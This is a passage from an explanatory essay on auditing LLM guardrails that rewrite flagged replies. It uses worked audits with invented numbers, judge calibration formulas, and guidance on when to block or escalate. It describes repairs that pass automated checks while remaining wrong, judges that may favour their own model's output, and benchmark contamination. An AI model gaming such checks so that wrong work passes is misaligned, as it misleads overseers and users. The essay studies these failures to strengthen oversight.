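- **Delete the flagged span:** remove the suspect text. This shows whether the rewriter does more than erase the evidence.
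- **Retry without feedback:** ask the original model again. This shows what the checker's comments contribute.

Verma and colleagues included a retry baseline but not deletion, and Mulakkayala and colleagues did the opposite. Reviewers should judge all the results together, without knowing which treatment produced each one. They should not see two versions of the same reply in one session, because they may compare the versions with each other instead of with the rubric.

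### A worked audit

In this invented example, a guardrail flags 1,000 outputs and 950 pass after repair, so the company reports a 95% success rate. In a blind review of 200 randomly chosen outputs from the 950, reviewers find 130 correct, 50 wrong and 20 uncertain.

The overfitting rate is 50/200, or 25%, with a 95% interval from 19.5% to 31.4%. If all the uncertain repairs are wrong, the rate is 35%. So between 65% and 75% of accepted repairs are correct, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are. Since 95% of flagged outputs passed, the share of flagged outputs that received a correct repair is between 0.95 × 65% and 0.95 × 75%, or roughly 62% to 71%. Sampling error widens this range to about 55% to 76%.

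Suppose that the log also shows which attempt produced each audited repair:

| Accepted on attempt | Audited | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 102 | 18 | 10 | 14% |
| 2 | 40 | 19 | 16 | 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 16 | 5 | 53% |

The last row is based on only 30 repairs, so the true share of wrong repairs could be anywhere from 36% to 70%. Even so, the third attempt clearly does worse than the first. Dropping it would cut the pass rate from 95% to about 81%, but would probably remove more wrong repairs than correct ones.

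The reviewers' reasons suggest what to fix. Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong repairs left part of the fault in place, 12 introduced a new error and 18 no longer answered the question. Giving the rewriter the full policy might help with the first group, while the third needs a checker that has access to the user's request. If 9 of the 50 came from faultless drafts, a more precise checker would have prevented those 9.

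The baselines put these results in context. Suppose that similar audits of the other treatments give these estimates for all 1,000 flagged outputs:

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 300 | 650 | 50 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Delete the flagged span | 420 | 480 | 60 | 40 |
| Retry without feedback | 480 | 90 | 30 | 400 |
| Repair with feedback | 617 | 238 | 95 | 50 |

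Repair produces the largest number of correct replies, but it also releases more than twice as many wrong ones as retrying, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong reply does. The audit is needed to see this tradeoff, because the pass rates alone, 95% for repair and 60% for retrying, clearly favor repair.

### Objections

#### Human review costs too much

If two people each spend five minutes on each of 200 repairs, the audit takes about 33 person-hours, plus time to settle disagreements. Running the models is cheap by comparison. Masimov and colleagues paid $51.82 in model charges for a study that produced 1,920 answers, excluding the time of the researchers and the internist.

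A smaller audit can still be useful. If reviewers found 13 wrong repairs among 50, the interval would run from about 16% to 40%. That is too wide to distinguish two similar guardrails, but narrow enough to reject a claim that 95% of flagged outputs end up correct.

A model judge can extend a human audit if the evaluators correct for its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. Let q₁ be the share of correct repairs that the judge approves, q₀ the share of wrong repairs that it rejects, and *p* the share of all repairs that it approves. The true share of correct repairs, θ, satisfies

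*p* = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), so θ = (*p* + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Suppose the judge approves 117 of the 130 correct repairs in the audit and rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones, so q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.6. If it approves 70% of next month's repairs, the corrected estimate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. But 50 wrong repairs give only a rough estimate of q₀, and that uncertainty alone could put the answer between about 45% and 68%. The interval therefore has to account for uncertainty in both the calibration set and the new repairs. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed, so a new rewriter requires new human labels.

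#### People disagree about the intent

On average, METR's maintainers considered the merged human patches 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their rejections were probably about final details. A rubric can allow for this by separating requirements, such as the correct refund terms, from preferences, such as a friendlier tone.

Evaluators can also disagree about what the task requires. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, four tasks seemed to have no safe repair. When the researchers dropped the requirement that a repaired program's output exactly match the old version's, all four had correct repairs. Evaluators who cannot agree on such a requirement should report the results with and without it.

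A language model may not settle these disputes reliably. One model flagged 20 of the 73 sets of requirements in *Accepted but Wrong* as too strict. Three people, including the first author, then reviewed 40 of the sets without seeing the model's verdicts. They upheld none of the 11 flags in that sample, but a majority found one set too strict that the model had not flagged.

#### The judge may be related to the rewriter

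A judge built on the rewriter's model may share its misunderstandings, as in the essay experiment where GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, but a different model is not always better. Chen and colleagues compared release checks built from tests that four models had written. The strongest model's tests worked best, and a model's own tests were no worse than other models' tests at catching its wrong repairs. This comparison is weak evidence because it covered only 21 tasks and was not part of the original plan, but it suggests that a capable related judge can be more useful than a weak unrelated one.

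Evaluators can test whether the judge favors repairs by its own model by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers, separately for each rewriter. If the judge approves many more wrong repairs by its own model than by others, evaluators should replace it or correct for the difference.

#### Held-out checks wear out

Public tests can end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

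A private check becomes less reliable as people base decisions on its results. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a guardrail on 200 held-out cases, and each version is truly right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 75% by luck, or about 86% with only 19 cases, and the company would report an improvement that does not exist.

The remedy is to log every use of the held-out cases, move them into the ordinary test set once they have influenced a decision, and collect new ones from recent conversations. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping older versions of a benchmark and rerunning some systems on them. Otherwise, a drop in score could reflect harder cases instead of a worse guardrail.

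### When to block or ask a person

The scoring used to find the best number of attempts (1 for a correct reply, 0 for a fallback, −*C* for a wrong one) can also be applied to the audit's results to compare treatments. In the worked example, without the uncertain replies, repair scores 617 − 238*C* and retrying without feedback scores 480 − 90*C*. Repair is the best choice only if *C* is below about 0.9. Retrying is best between there and about 5.3, and blocking is best above that. If the company can only repair or block, blocking is better once *C* exceeds 2.6.

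A shop might set *C* low for a wrong refund period because the mistake would require little more than an apology, while a hospital would set it far higher for a wrong dose. The fallback's value also varies. "Please ask a member of staff" is nearly harmless during opening hours but could be dangerous for someone who needs urgent help at night.

Blocking is also better when the rewriter lacks the information it needs, as with the gift-card question, or when the checker cannot detect the likely fault. If the facts exist but the guardrail cannot access them, it is better to refer the case to a person who can look them up.

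Human reviewers can also miss faults. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes a test in which a person reviewed outputs from an automated hiring process. The share of outputs with at least one fabrication fell only from 96.7% to 75.0%. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the subtler faults, such as a dropped qualifier or a plausible new claim. A reviewer of repaired replies should therefore have the request, the source, a list of every changed claim, and enough time to check them.

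Reviewers' time is best spent where errors are most likely. In the cardiology study, 27% of the accepted claims that a second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. A company could hold disputed repairs for a person to review, release the rest, and audit a random sample of those it released. Customers in a live chat will not wait for a review, so the guardrail can send the fallback immediately and have a staff member follow up.
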